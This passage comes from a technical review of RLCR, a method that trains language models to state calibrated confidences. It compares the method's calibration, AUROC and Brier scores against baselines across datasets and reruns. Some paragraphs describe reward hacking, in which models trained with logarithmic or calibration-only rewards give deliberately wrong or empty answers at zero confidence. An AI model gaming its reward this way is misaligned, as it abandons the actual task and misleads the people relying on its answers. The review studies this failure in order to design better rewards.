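Damani and colleagues compare RLCR with the untrained model and with five ways of getting a confidence for the correctness-only model's answers. The simplest is to ask that model to state its confidence as a number. Two others use a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict from the question and finished solution whether the answer is right. One classifier is trained with a logarithmic loss and the other with a squared-error (Brier) loss. The fourth uses a linear probe to make the same prediction from the model's final-layer activations. The fifth, answer probability, is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

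| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unseen ECE | Unseen Brier score | Unseen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, log-loss classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Correctness-only, Brier classifier | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only, probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
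| Correctness-only, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the unseen datasets, correctness-only training raised the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which is still seven times RLCR's in-domain ECE. RLCR's AUROC hardly changed between HotpotQA and the unseen datasets, so on average its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones transferred much better than its calibration.

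RLCR's confidences also varied more, covering the whole range from 0 to 1 on the unseen datasets. The correctness-only model usually stated near-certainty, and when it gave a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, it was right only about 30% of the time.

RLCR was also slightly more accurate on the unseen datasets, at 56.2% against 53.9% for correctness-only training. Nearly all of this difference comes from the two mathematics datasets, where RLCR scored six or seven percentage points higher.

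### The six datasets

The averages hide very different results. The table lists the datasets from hardest to easiest for the RLCR model.

| Test set | Correct, RLCR | ECE, untrained | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
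| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

RLCR did best on TriviaQA, but the share of correct answers there was similar to that in training, so it was an easy test of whether average confidence matches accuracy. The AUROC of 0.73, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is more informative. The questions came without paragraphs, so the model must have used some sign of error other than missing evidence.

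On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, ECE fell from 0.81 to 0.34, but the model remained badly overconfident. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the remaining error, because the gap in an underconfident bin cannot exceed the share of correct answers there. Overconfidence therefore accounts for at least 0.22. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name, remarked that this person was not well known in the field, and stated a confidence of 0.25. The correctness-only model gave a different wrong name and stated 100 out of 100. The RLCR model's 0.25 is a far better warning, but it is still twice the model's accuracy on this dataset.

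On CommonsenseQA, RLCR's ECE was 0.30, while the untrained model's was 0.00. Most of RLCR's calibration error must be underconfidence, because overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the model's error rate, which was 0.087. Underconfidence therefore accounts for at least 0.21, and the model's average confidence must have been between 0.61 and 0.79. It was probably close to 0.61, because an average of 0.79 would require every wrong answer to have a confidence of 1, which is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.73.

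The untrained model's perfect score on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence, like the correctness-only model's 0.09. Judging by its ECEs on the other datasets, the untrained model probably stated a confidence of about 0.9 or more almost everywhere, and it answered 89% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. RLCR removed this habit, which hurt calibration on most datasets but not on this one. RLCR's CommonsenseQA result resembles that of Rewarding Doubt, whose ECE there was 0.29 and probably also reflected too much caution. The two methods used different base models, rewards and training questions.

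On GPQA, a test of expert science questions, RLCR brought the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy, and ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.16. There is no clear evidence that the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones, because the 95% confidence interval for RLCR's AUROC runs from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.60. The Brier score was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by stating a confidence of 0.5 every time.

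The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, were nearly the reverse. RLCR had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for correctness-only training, and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.20. ECE doesn't show this improvement, since it was about 0.2 for all three models. Part of RLCR's ECE must come from underconfidence, because 0.20 is higher than its error rate of 0.137. The other two models were probably overconfident.

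On the harder problems of MATH-500, AUROC was almost as good, at 0.72, but the Brier score was poor, at 0.25. The model was most likely overconfident, which cancelled the benefit of ranking its answers fairly well.

The model's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well on four of the six datasets, with AUROC between 0.72 and 0.74, and much less well on the two where the model was wrong most often. Users most need to pick out the good answers on those two datasets, because there are few of them. The model was too confident on the hardest dataset and too cautious on the easiest, and the datasets in between probably follow the same pattern.

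### How far confidence adapts to a new dataset

A constant confidence is again a useful baseline. Damani and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their published accuracies are enough to work it out. On a dataset where a share a of the answers is correct, a constant confidence c has a Brier score of

a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

If a model states the same confidence for every answer, its Brier score, averaged over datasets with equal weight, is lowest when that confidence equals the average accuracy m. The average score is then m(1 − m). For RLCR's six unseen datasets, m is 0.56, which gives a score of about 0.25.

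The table compares RLCR with this constant and with a second baseline, which assigns every answer in a dataset a confidence equal to the model's true accuracy on that dataset. The second baseline's average confidence is therefore exactly right, but its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones within a dataset.

| Test set | Brier score, always 0.56 | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score, dataset's own accuracy |
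|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

RLCR beats the fixed confidence of 0.56 on five of the six datasets, so its confidence is informative in new domains. On average, though, it closes slightly less than half of the gap between that fixed confidence and a baseline that always uses the dataset's own accuracy as its confidence. RLCR beats this second baseline only on TriviaQA. Some of RLCR's improvement over the fixed 0.56 comes from ranking answers within a dataset, so adjusting its overall confidence to each dataset's difficulty may account for even less of the gap.

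Choosing 0.56 relies on the test results, which gives the constant a small advantage. But always stating a confidence of 0.62, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA, would also have averaged 0.25.

The ECE values allow a more direct check on the level of confidence, because average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE. RLCR's average confidence was at most 0.46 on SimpleQA and at least 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, so it rose with accuracy by at least 0.15. Under the same limits on underconfidence and overconfidence as before, it rose by at most 0.57, while accuracy rose by 0.79. The true increase in confidence was probably near 0.15, because RLCR seems to be almost entirely overconfident on SimpleQA and almost entirely underconfident on CommonsenseQA.

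The model's stated confidence on unfamiliar kinds of questions is therefore usually too close to the middle of the range. A stated confidence of 0.6 could come from a dataset where the model is nearly always right or from one where it usually fails.

### Separately trained classifiers

On HotpotQA, the two classifiers did almost as well as RLCR, but they required running a second 7-billion-parameter model. Their results on the unseen datasets were erratic.

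| Test set | Brier score, log-loss classifier | Brier score, Brier classifier | Brier score, probe | Brier score, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| GPQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| MATH-500 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The Brier classifier had the best score of any method on SimpleQA, 0.11, and the worst on GSM8K, 0.55. Its ECE on GSM8K was 0.63, and most of that error has to be underconfidence, because the correctness-only model solved 80% of the problems. Perhaps the classifier learned from HotpotQA that answers without supporting paragraphs are usually wrong, and so gave low confidence to every question that came without them. That would look like excellent calibration on SimpleQA but fail on GSM8K. The probe had a similar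 problem with CommonsenseQA, where its average confidence was below 0.3 on questions that the model got right 91% of the time.

The two classifiers received the same solutions, started from the same model and differed only in their loss. Their ECEs on HotpotQA were similar, at 0.07 and 0.09. But for the same SimpleQA answers, the log-loss classifier's average confidence must have been above 0.5 and the Brier classifier's below 0.2. Their performance in training did not determine their behavior on other datasets, which the theoretical guarantee for proper scoring rules does not cover.

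RLCR does better mostly because it avoids failures of this size. Its worst Brier score was 0.27, compared with 0.53, 0.55 and 0.75 for the other three methods. It is also the only method in the experiment whose average Brier score on the unseen datasets beats the best constant confidence. For the correctness-only model, that constant would score 0.25, while the better of the two classifiers scored 0.27.

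Answer probability, which requires no confidence training, was far too high on almost every dataset because the model's answer is usually fixed by the end of its reasoning. It still separated correct from incorrect answers better than RLCR did on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K. On factual questions it was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on SimpleQA.

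Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons for RLCR's better transfer. First, the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Removing that analysis at test time raised the unseen ECE from 0.21 to 0.26. Second, the model has to keep adjusting its confidence during training as its answers improve, which might make the skill more robust. Third, the same model solves the question and judges the answer, so it can use the representations behind its solution when judging. The main results don't show which of these explanations are right. Two training runs with different random seeds might also differ on new domains, as the two classifiers did, and the published confidence intervals would not reflect that.

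### Repeats with other models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two other open models.

| Model and training | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unseen accuracy | Unseen ECE | Unseen Brier score | Unseen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, untrained | 0.79 | 0.55 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-2, correctness-only | 0.38 | 0.51 | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
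| OLMo-2, RLCR | 0.09 | 0.58 | 49.3% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.34 | 0.53 | 62.8% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3, correctness-only | 0.36 | 0.53 | 65.5% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, RLCR | 0.23 | 0.58 | 65.6% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

RLCR again improved both level and discrimination on the unseen datasets and beat the best constant confidence, which would score 0.25 for OLMo-2 and 0.23 for Qwen3. Oddly, Qwen3 was better calibrated on the unseen datasets than on HotpotQA. Both models also ranked their answers better on unseen questions than on HotpotQA. HotpotQA's exact-match grading may explain some of this, since a model can lose a point over wording it had no reason to doubt.

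An independent rerun by Yu and colleagues was less successful. They trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with RLCR on the same data as in their test of Rewarding Doubt, 10,000 HotpotQA questions without any paragraphs. ECE on HotpotQA was between 0.18 and 0.24, far above 0.03. Averaged over TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open, it was 0.16 for Llama, 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral. By this measure, the trained confidence did no better than a constant confidence equal to the model's HotpotQA accuracy, which would have given 0.16, 0.19 and 0.14.

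The ranking of answers by confidence held up better. AUROC averaged 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68 on the unseen sets, close to Damani and colleagues' 0.68 and to the 0.67 to 0.75 that Yu and colleagues measured on HotpotQA. With an AUROC of 0.7, it is somewhat too strong to describe RLCR as drifting towards a near-constant confidence, as Yu and colleagues do, but Rewarding Doubt did rank answers better with all three base models, at 0.74 to 0.77. Yu and colleagues' rerun of RLCR used half as many questions, different grading and no missing-paragraph design, and any of these could have weakened the training.

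Sometimes the reward has not changed the model's confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with an RLCR-style reward. In the longest run, 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence against the method. But the results fit how GRPO works, because it can only reinforce confidences that the model already states some of the time. If all 32 responses to a question state about 0.92, the penalty hardly distinguishes between them. Damani and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, whose in-domain ECE fell only from 0.34 to 0.23, may have had a milder form of this problem.

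### Other rewards on the same questions

Damani and colleagues also trained on HotpotQA with several alternative rewards. The table omits one that collapsed completely.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unseen accuracy | Unseen ECE | Unseen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6% | 0.21 | 0.67 |
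| Calibration only, answers fixed | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one made almost no difference to transfer. In theory, the logarithmic penalty should be riskier because it can reward deliberately wrong answers. With one point for a correct answer and an unscaled logarithmic score, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores higher on average by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task that involved guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. The log-trained model's accuracy fell to zero because it always gave an invalid answer, while the RLCR model reached 34.4% with an ECE of 0.02. They found no sign of this behavior on HotpotQA.

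Tan and colleagues did find this behaviour, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B and their own version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. Accuracy on the easiest questions was 20% with the logarithmic reward, compared with 63% with correctness-only training. On the hardest questions, it was 2% compared with 21%. On ordinary HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward barely changed accuracy. RLCR's squared penalty didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on either version. Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size also prevented the collapse. The absence of this behaviour in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run therefore doesn't show that an unscaled logarithmic reward is safe.

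When training could change the whole response, removing the point for correctness made the model collapse. It started from the correctness-only checkpoint but soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. Its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was a perfect 0. SaySelf used essentially the same reward in 2024 without such a collapse.

A variant of calibration-only training updated only the uncertainty analysis and the confidence, not the reasoning or answer. The model kept its accuracy and had a good in-domain ECE, but its AUROC was only 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.57 on the unseen sets. It had learned roughly how often it is right on HotpotQA, but not which of its answers are right. Rewarding Doubt also trained only the confidence and reached an in-domain AUROC of 0.86, so keeping the answers fixed is probably not what caused the low AUROC. Damani and colleagues suspect that the earlier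 correctness-only training left too little variety in the model's output to learn from. They also suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may reinforce each other.

The abstention reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This trains a model only to judge whether its chance of success is above or below one half, so the poor calibration of confidences elicited afterwards is unsurprising. In this test the prompt also forbade abstaining, which ruled out the behaviour the reward had trained.

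### Confidence in rival answers

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected without knowing the right answer. If a question has only one correct answer, a model's confidences in different answers to it should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, RLCR's sums clustered around 1. On the out-of-domain datasets they examined, its sums exceeded 1, but by less than the correctness-only model's. A user could run the same check on unlabelled questions from a new domain. It would detect the overconfidence seen on SimpleQA, but not the excess caution on CommonsenseQA.

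Stated confidence also depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Damani and colleagues found that confidence usually changed little when they resampled only the uncertainty analysis for a fixed solution, but varied more when they sampled new solutions to the same question. Yu and colleagues found that responses from their RLCR-trained Llama model often stated quite different confidences even when they reached the same answer. Both findings suggest that a single stated confidence is a somewhat noisy estimate of how likely an answer is to be right.

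Training a model to list the rival answers together does not solve the problem. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence, and used the format reward to keep the sum at or below 1. On a harder version of HotpotQA, in which every question lacked at least one key paragraph, the ECE of the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. They attribute this to the model's strong tendency to make the three confidences add up to exactly 1, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The confidences cannot always have added up to 1, because the ECE for the whole set, 0.44, implies an average sum of at most about 0.74. Even so, the model gave far too little probability to all three answers being wrong, and reinforcement learning did not correct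 this even on the questions it was trained on.

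## RLCR trained on mathematics and tested on facts and science

Damani and colleagues ran a second RLCR experiment, training on mathematics and testing mainly on factual questions. Learning to judge whether its mathematical answers are correct may teach a model little about judging whether it has recalled a fact correctly.

The problems came from Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Damani and colleagues kept only those that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves at most 70% of the time. They also required numerical answers, which are easy to check, because errors by the checking program can make training unstable. This left 15,000 problems. Training again started from Qwen2.5-7B and made one pass through the data.

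### A warm-up on 500 written analyses

RLCR alone produced vague uncertainty analyses on mathematics, which rarely referred to particular steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a short supervised warm-up before the reinforcement learning. They took the untrained model's solutions to 500 problems and had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, write a step-by-step analysis of each in the first person, as if checking its own work. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the solutions with these analyses attached. The examples contained no confidence scores from DeepSeek-R1, so the warm-up taught the model how to examine a solution, but it had to learn which score to give during the reinforcement learning.

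One published example shows the difference. Five friends have each watched some superhero films, several of them together, and the question is how many different films they saw. The answer is 63. The version without the warm-up answered 71, because it had forgotten to subtract the films that only some of the friends shared. Its analysis discussed a possible ambiguity in the wording, and it stated a confidence of 0.6. The version with the warm-up answered 76, having added those films where it should have subtracted them. Its analysis picked out that very step as unjustified, and it stated 0.3. Both answers are wrong, but only the second analysis found the actual mistake. (Damani and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often the analyses are this good.)

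### Average results

Damani and colleagues count held-out Big-Math problems, GSM8K and MATH-500 as in-domain. The unseen test sets are SimpleQA, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA and HotpotQA.

| Method | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Unseen accuracy | Unseen ECE | Unseen Brier score | Unseen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Correctness-only, stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
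| Correctness-only, log-loss classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Correctness-only, Brier classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| RLCR with warm-up | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

On mathematics, ECE was 0.26 for the correctness-only model, 0.10 for plain RLCR and 0.08 for RLCR with the warm-up. The warm-up made a much bigger difference to discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with plain RLCR on a different set of mathematics problems, and ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

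The two classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics but only 0.55 and 0.57 on the unseen datasets. Both had an ECE of 0.05 on held-out Big-Math problems, but on SimpleQA it was 0.64 for the log-loss classifier and 0.11 for the Brier classifier. Their results on SimpleQA had also differed widely when they were trained on HotpotQA.

Plain RLCR again transferred better, though by a much smaller margin than after HotpotQA training. Its average Brier score on the unseen datasets was 0.28, the same as the Brier classifier's and worse than the 0.25 from a constant confidence of 0.51. A constant confidence of 0.69, the model's accuracy on held-out Big-Math problems, would also have scored 0.28, with an average ECE of 0.26. By these averages, plain RLCR did about as well on unseen questions as a model that always reported its training success rate. The warmed-up version had a better Brier score,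 0.24, but got many more questions wrong. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reran plain RLCR on Big-Math with the same base model and a different mix of unseen datasets, and found an average ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.54.

### The five unseen datasets

| Test set | Correct, RLCR | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, with warm-up | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
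| SimpleQA | 12.0% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 43.3% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 48.3% | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 61.0% | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.1% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Plain RLCR's ECE was low on TriviaQA and GPQA, fair on HotpotQA, and high on the hardest and easiest datasets. A model with nearly the same average confidence on every dataset, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.65, would produce nearly this pattern.

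The model seems to have adjusted its confidence between datasets, but not sensibly. The bounding method used for the HotpotQA-trained model puts this model's average confidence between 0.42 and 0.66 on SimpleQA, most likely near the top of that range, and between 0.56 and 0.76 on CommonsenseQA, most likely near the bottom. It was therefore probably more confident about SimpleQA's obscure facts, where it was right about one time in eight, than about CommonsenseQA's everyday knowledge, where it was right nine times in ten. The HotpotQA-trained model was correctly more confident on CommonsenseQA than on SimpleQA.

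On GPQA, the average confidence was at most 0.53, so the model probably lowered its confidence for difficult science questions. Like mathematics problems, these take several steps of reasoning. SimpleQA questions take none, and a made-up name gives the model nothing to check. Commonsense questions often have loose wording and several plausible answers, so the model would have found many ambiguities in them if it had learned to look for ambiguity, as its analysis of the superhero problem suggests. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for the errors in opposite directions on SimpleQA and the commonsense questions.

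Discrimination transferred unevenly. AUROC rose by 0.16 over the untrained model on TriviaQA, and by 0.07 or 0.08 on HotpotQA and GPQA. It did not rise on CommonsenseQA, and on SimpleQA it went from 0.50 to 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.54.

Training on mathematics does sometimes improve calibration on SimpleQA. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports that another model trained only on mathematics became much better calibrated on SimpleQA than the model it started from, although its accuracy there was extremely low.

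### Filtering answers when AUROC is near 0.5

Users often want a confidence in order to filter: they keep the answers the model is most sure of and check or discard the rest. Plain RLCR answered about 520 of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions correctly. Suppose a user keeps the more confident half of its answers. With an AUROC of exactly 0.5, that half would contain about 260 correct answers, so 12% of the kept answers would be right, the same as before filtering. With an AUROC of 0.52 the share would be roughly 13%, and with the warmed-up version's 0.60 roughly 15%. On TriviaQA, where plain RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67, keeping the more confident half would raise the share of correct answers from 61% to about 73%. (These estimates assume that the confidences of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.)

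Scaling all the SimpleQA confidences down to an average of 0.12 would improve calibration, but the user would learn only to distrust the model's answers on the dataset as a whole.

If confidence really was higher on SimpleQA than on CommonsenseQA, a user who applied one cutoff to a mix of questions from both would keep many wrong answers about obscure facts and reject many correct answers about everyday matters. AUROC within each dataset does not measure this problem, because it is computed only from answers in the same dataset.

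Rodriguez and Rohrbach retested the models that Damani and colleagues had released, measuring coverage, the share of answers a user can keep without exceeding a given error rate. Averaged over the five unseen datasets, plain RLCR's coverage was 4.9% when at most 5% of the kept answers could be wrong, and 20.0% when 10% could be. A user would get the same 20.0% by accepting every answer on CommonsenseQA, where just under 10% were wrong, and none on the other four datasets. Coverage at these levels therefore depends more on one easy dataset than on the model's confidence. The correctness-only model, whose confidence was nearly useless for ranking answers, also reached 20.0% when 15% could be wrong.

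This also explains why the warmed-up version had lower coverage on the unseen datasets despite a better AUROC. Its coverage was 0.0% and 7.5% for the same two error rates. It was right on only 77.6% of CommonsenseQA questions, so a user could no longer accept all its answers on that dataset. Partly because of such results, Rodriguez and Rohrbach dropped the warm-up from their experiments. On mathematics, the warm-up did not reduce accuracy, and it increased coverage when higher error rates were allowed. At 25%, coverage was 82.2% with the warm-up and 61.4% without it.

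### Numbers in the answer field

The warm-up lowered average accuracy on the unseen datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Accuracy fell most on the two multiple-choice sets, by 12.5 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 10.7 on GPQA, and hardly at all on SimpleQA. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed.

Damani and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but wrote a wrong and apparently random number in the answer field. Every problem in its training had a numerical answer, so writing a number there had always been right. They had first suggested catastrophic forgetting as the explanation, in which training on one task erases abilities needed for others.

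They added a line to the prompt in which they told the model to be careful with the answer field and not to put arbitrary numbers there when the question was not about mathematics. They did not retrain the model.

| Model and prompt | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Unseen accuracy | Unseen ECE | Unseen Brier score | Unseen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
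| RLCR with warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| RLCR with warm-up, added line | 72.5% | 0.75 | 49.8% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Accuracy on the unseen datasets rose to 49.8%, which recovers six of the seven points lost after the warm-up. Most of the loss came from a habit about what to write in one field, rather than from damage to the model's knowledge of facts and science. The accuracy table alone is not enough to tell these two causes apart.

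Damani and colleagues attribute the habit to long training on mathematics. That can't be the only cause, because the plain RLCR model trained on the same 15,000 problems and did not show the habit. The 500 warm-up examples, which were also all mathematics, must have made the model more prone to it. Damani and colleagues suggest mixing other subjects into the training data or adding a penalty that keeps the model closer to its starting point.

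Calibration became slightly worse when the answers improved. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, close to plain RLCR's 0.60. AUROC may have fallen because some of the earlier errors were easy to recognise, such as a stray number in reply to a question about a person. The model states its confidence after the answer, so it could have given these responses low confidence, which would have raised AUROC. ECE may have risen simply because accuracy improved on CommonsenseQA, where the warmed-up version was probably already underconfident. Restoring accuracy there to about 90% without changing confidence would add around 0.025 to the average ECE, nearly the whole increase. Damani and colleagues give only averages for the added line, so neither explanation can be checked.

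The added line also lowered AUROC on mathematics, from 0.78 to 0.75, although stray numbers were not the problem there. Stated confidence evidently shifts a little with the wording of the prompt, so differences of a few hundredths between prompts deserve little weight. But the warm-up's advantage on unseen datasets looks much smaller once the model writes its answers properly. The model's average Brier score is then 0.25, no better than always stating a confidence of 0.5.

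### Is mathematics a worse training source?

Four of the test sets were unseen in both the HotpotQA experiment and this one. The table compares plain RLCR on these four after each kind of training.

| Test set | Correct, HotpotQA-trained | Correct, maths-trained | ECE, HotpotQA-trained | ECE, maths-trained | AUROC, HotpotQA-trained | AUROC, maths-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 12.0% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
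| GPQA | 41.5% | 43.3% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 61.0% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 90.1% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Average | 51.4% | 51.6% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The two models' accuracies differ by no more than two percentage points on every dataset, so differences in ECE come from the models' confidences and not from a change in base rate. The HotpotQA-trained model was better calibrated on three of the four datasets and had a higher AUROC on the same three. The gap in AUROC is clear on SimpleQA. On TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, the confidence intervals come very close or touch, and the difference on GPQA is well within the noise.

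Three of these datasets test knowledge more than reasoning, which favours a model trained on factual questions. On GPQA, the closest to mathematics, the maths-trained model did at least as well as the one trained on factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probes that estimate confidence from a model's internal activations transferred between datasets that call for similar reasoning, but not reliably between mathematics, logic and factual recall. This supports the idea that transfer depends on how similar the domains are, but only indirectly, because a probe is much simpler than a model that writes about its uncertainty.

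The training runs also differed in much besides subject. The HotpotQA run used 20,000 questions and a learning rate of one millionth, while the mathematics run used 15,000 problems and a learning rate five times as high. The HotpotQA training mix, with its missing paragraphs, was also harder for the model, which got 44% of such questions right, compared with 69% for the maths-trained model on Big-Math. These two rates are remarkably close to the average confidences that the models probably stated on SimpleQA, about 0.46 and 0.66. Perhaps each model fell back on its training level when it had no better clue. (The same idea fails on CommonsenseQA, where the maths-trained model was probably the less confident of the two.)

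The prompts may matter as much. The HotpotQA prompt gave detailed guidelines for the uncertainty analysis, such as naming specific doubts and mentioning other approaches that might lead to a different answer. The mathematics prompt only asked for an analysis. Damani and colleagues used the shorter prompt because the guidelines didn't help further on mathematics, but the guidelines might still have helped on facts. Each model was also tested with its own training prompt, so the HotpotQA-trained model had more detailed instructions on every dataset in the table.

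Results on the mathematics test sets are the best evidence that the subject itself is not the main problem. The HotpotQA-trained model ranked its mathematics answers at least as well as the model trained on mathematics with plain RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.72 on MATH-500 and 0.74 on GSM8K, compared with 0.67 and 0.63, although the comparison is not exact because the two models solved different problems. Plain RLCR on mathematics seems to have taught little discrimination, which left less to transfer. With the warm-up, AUROC on those two sets rose to 0.81 and 0.73. The average on the four shared datasets rose to 0.66, the same as with HotpotQA training, although stray numbers probably inflated that average.

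Rodriguez and Rohrbach used RLCR to train Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA. When at most 5% of the kept answers could be wrong, coverage on unseen datasets was 4.9% after mathematics and 7.8% after HotpotQA. At 10%, the order reversed, with 33.1% after mathematics and 14.1% after HotpotQA. Each average covers a different set of unseen datasets, so neither ordering is strong evidence about which source transfers better.

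For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration transferred worse to factual questions from this mathematics run than from this HotpotQA run. Testing whether mathematics is a worse source in general would require runs that share a prompt, a learning rate and a similar success rate in training, ideally with several random seeds for each source.

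## Later maths-trained methods: RL-ARC and behavioural calibration

One training run cannot show whether weak transfer from mathematics to factual questions is typical. Lee and Lee repeated the RLCR experiment on Big-Math with the same base model and two others. They also compared RLCR with their own method, RL-ARC, in which the model states a second confidence. Earlier, a group at ByteDance trained a small model on mathematics with a reward equivalent to RLCR's and tested it on SimpleQA.

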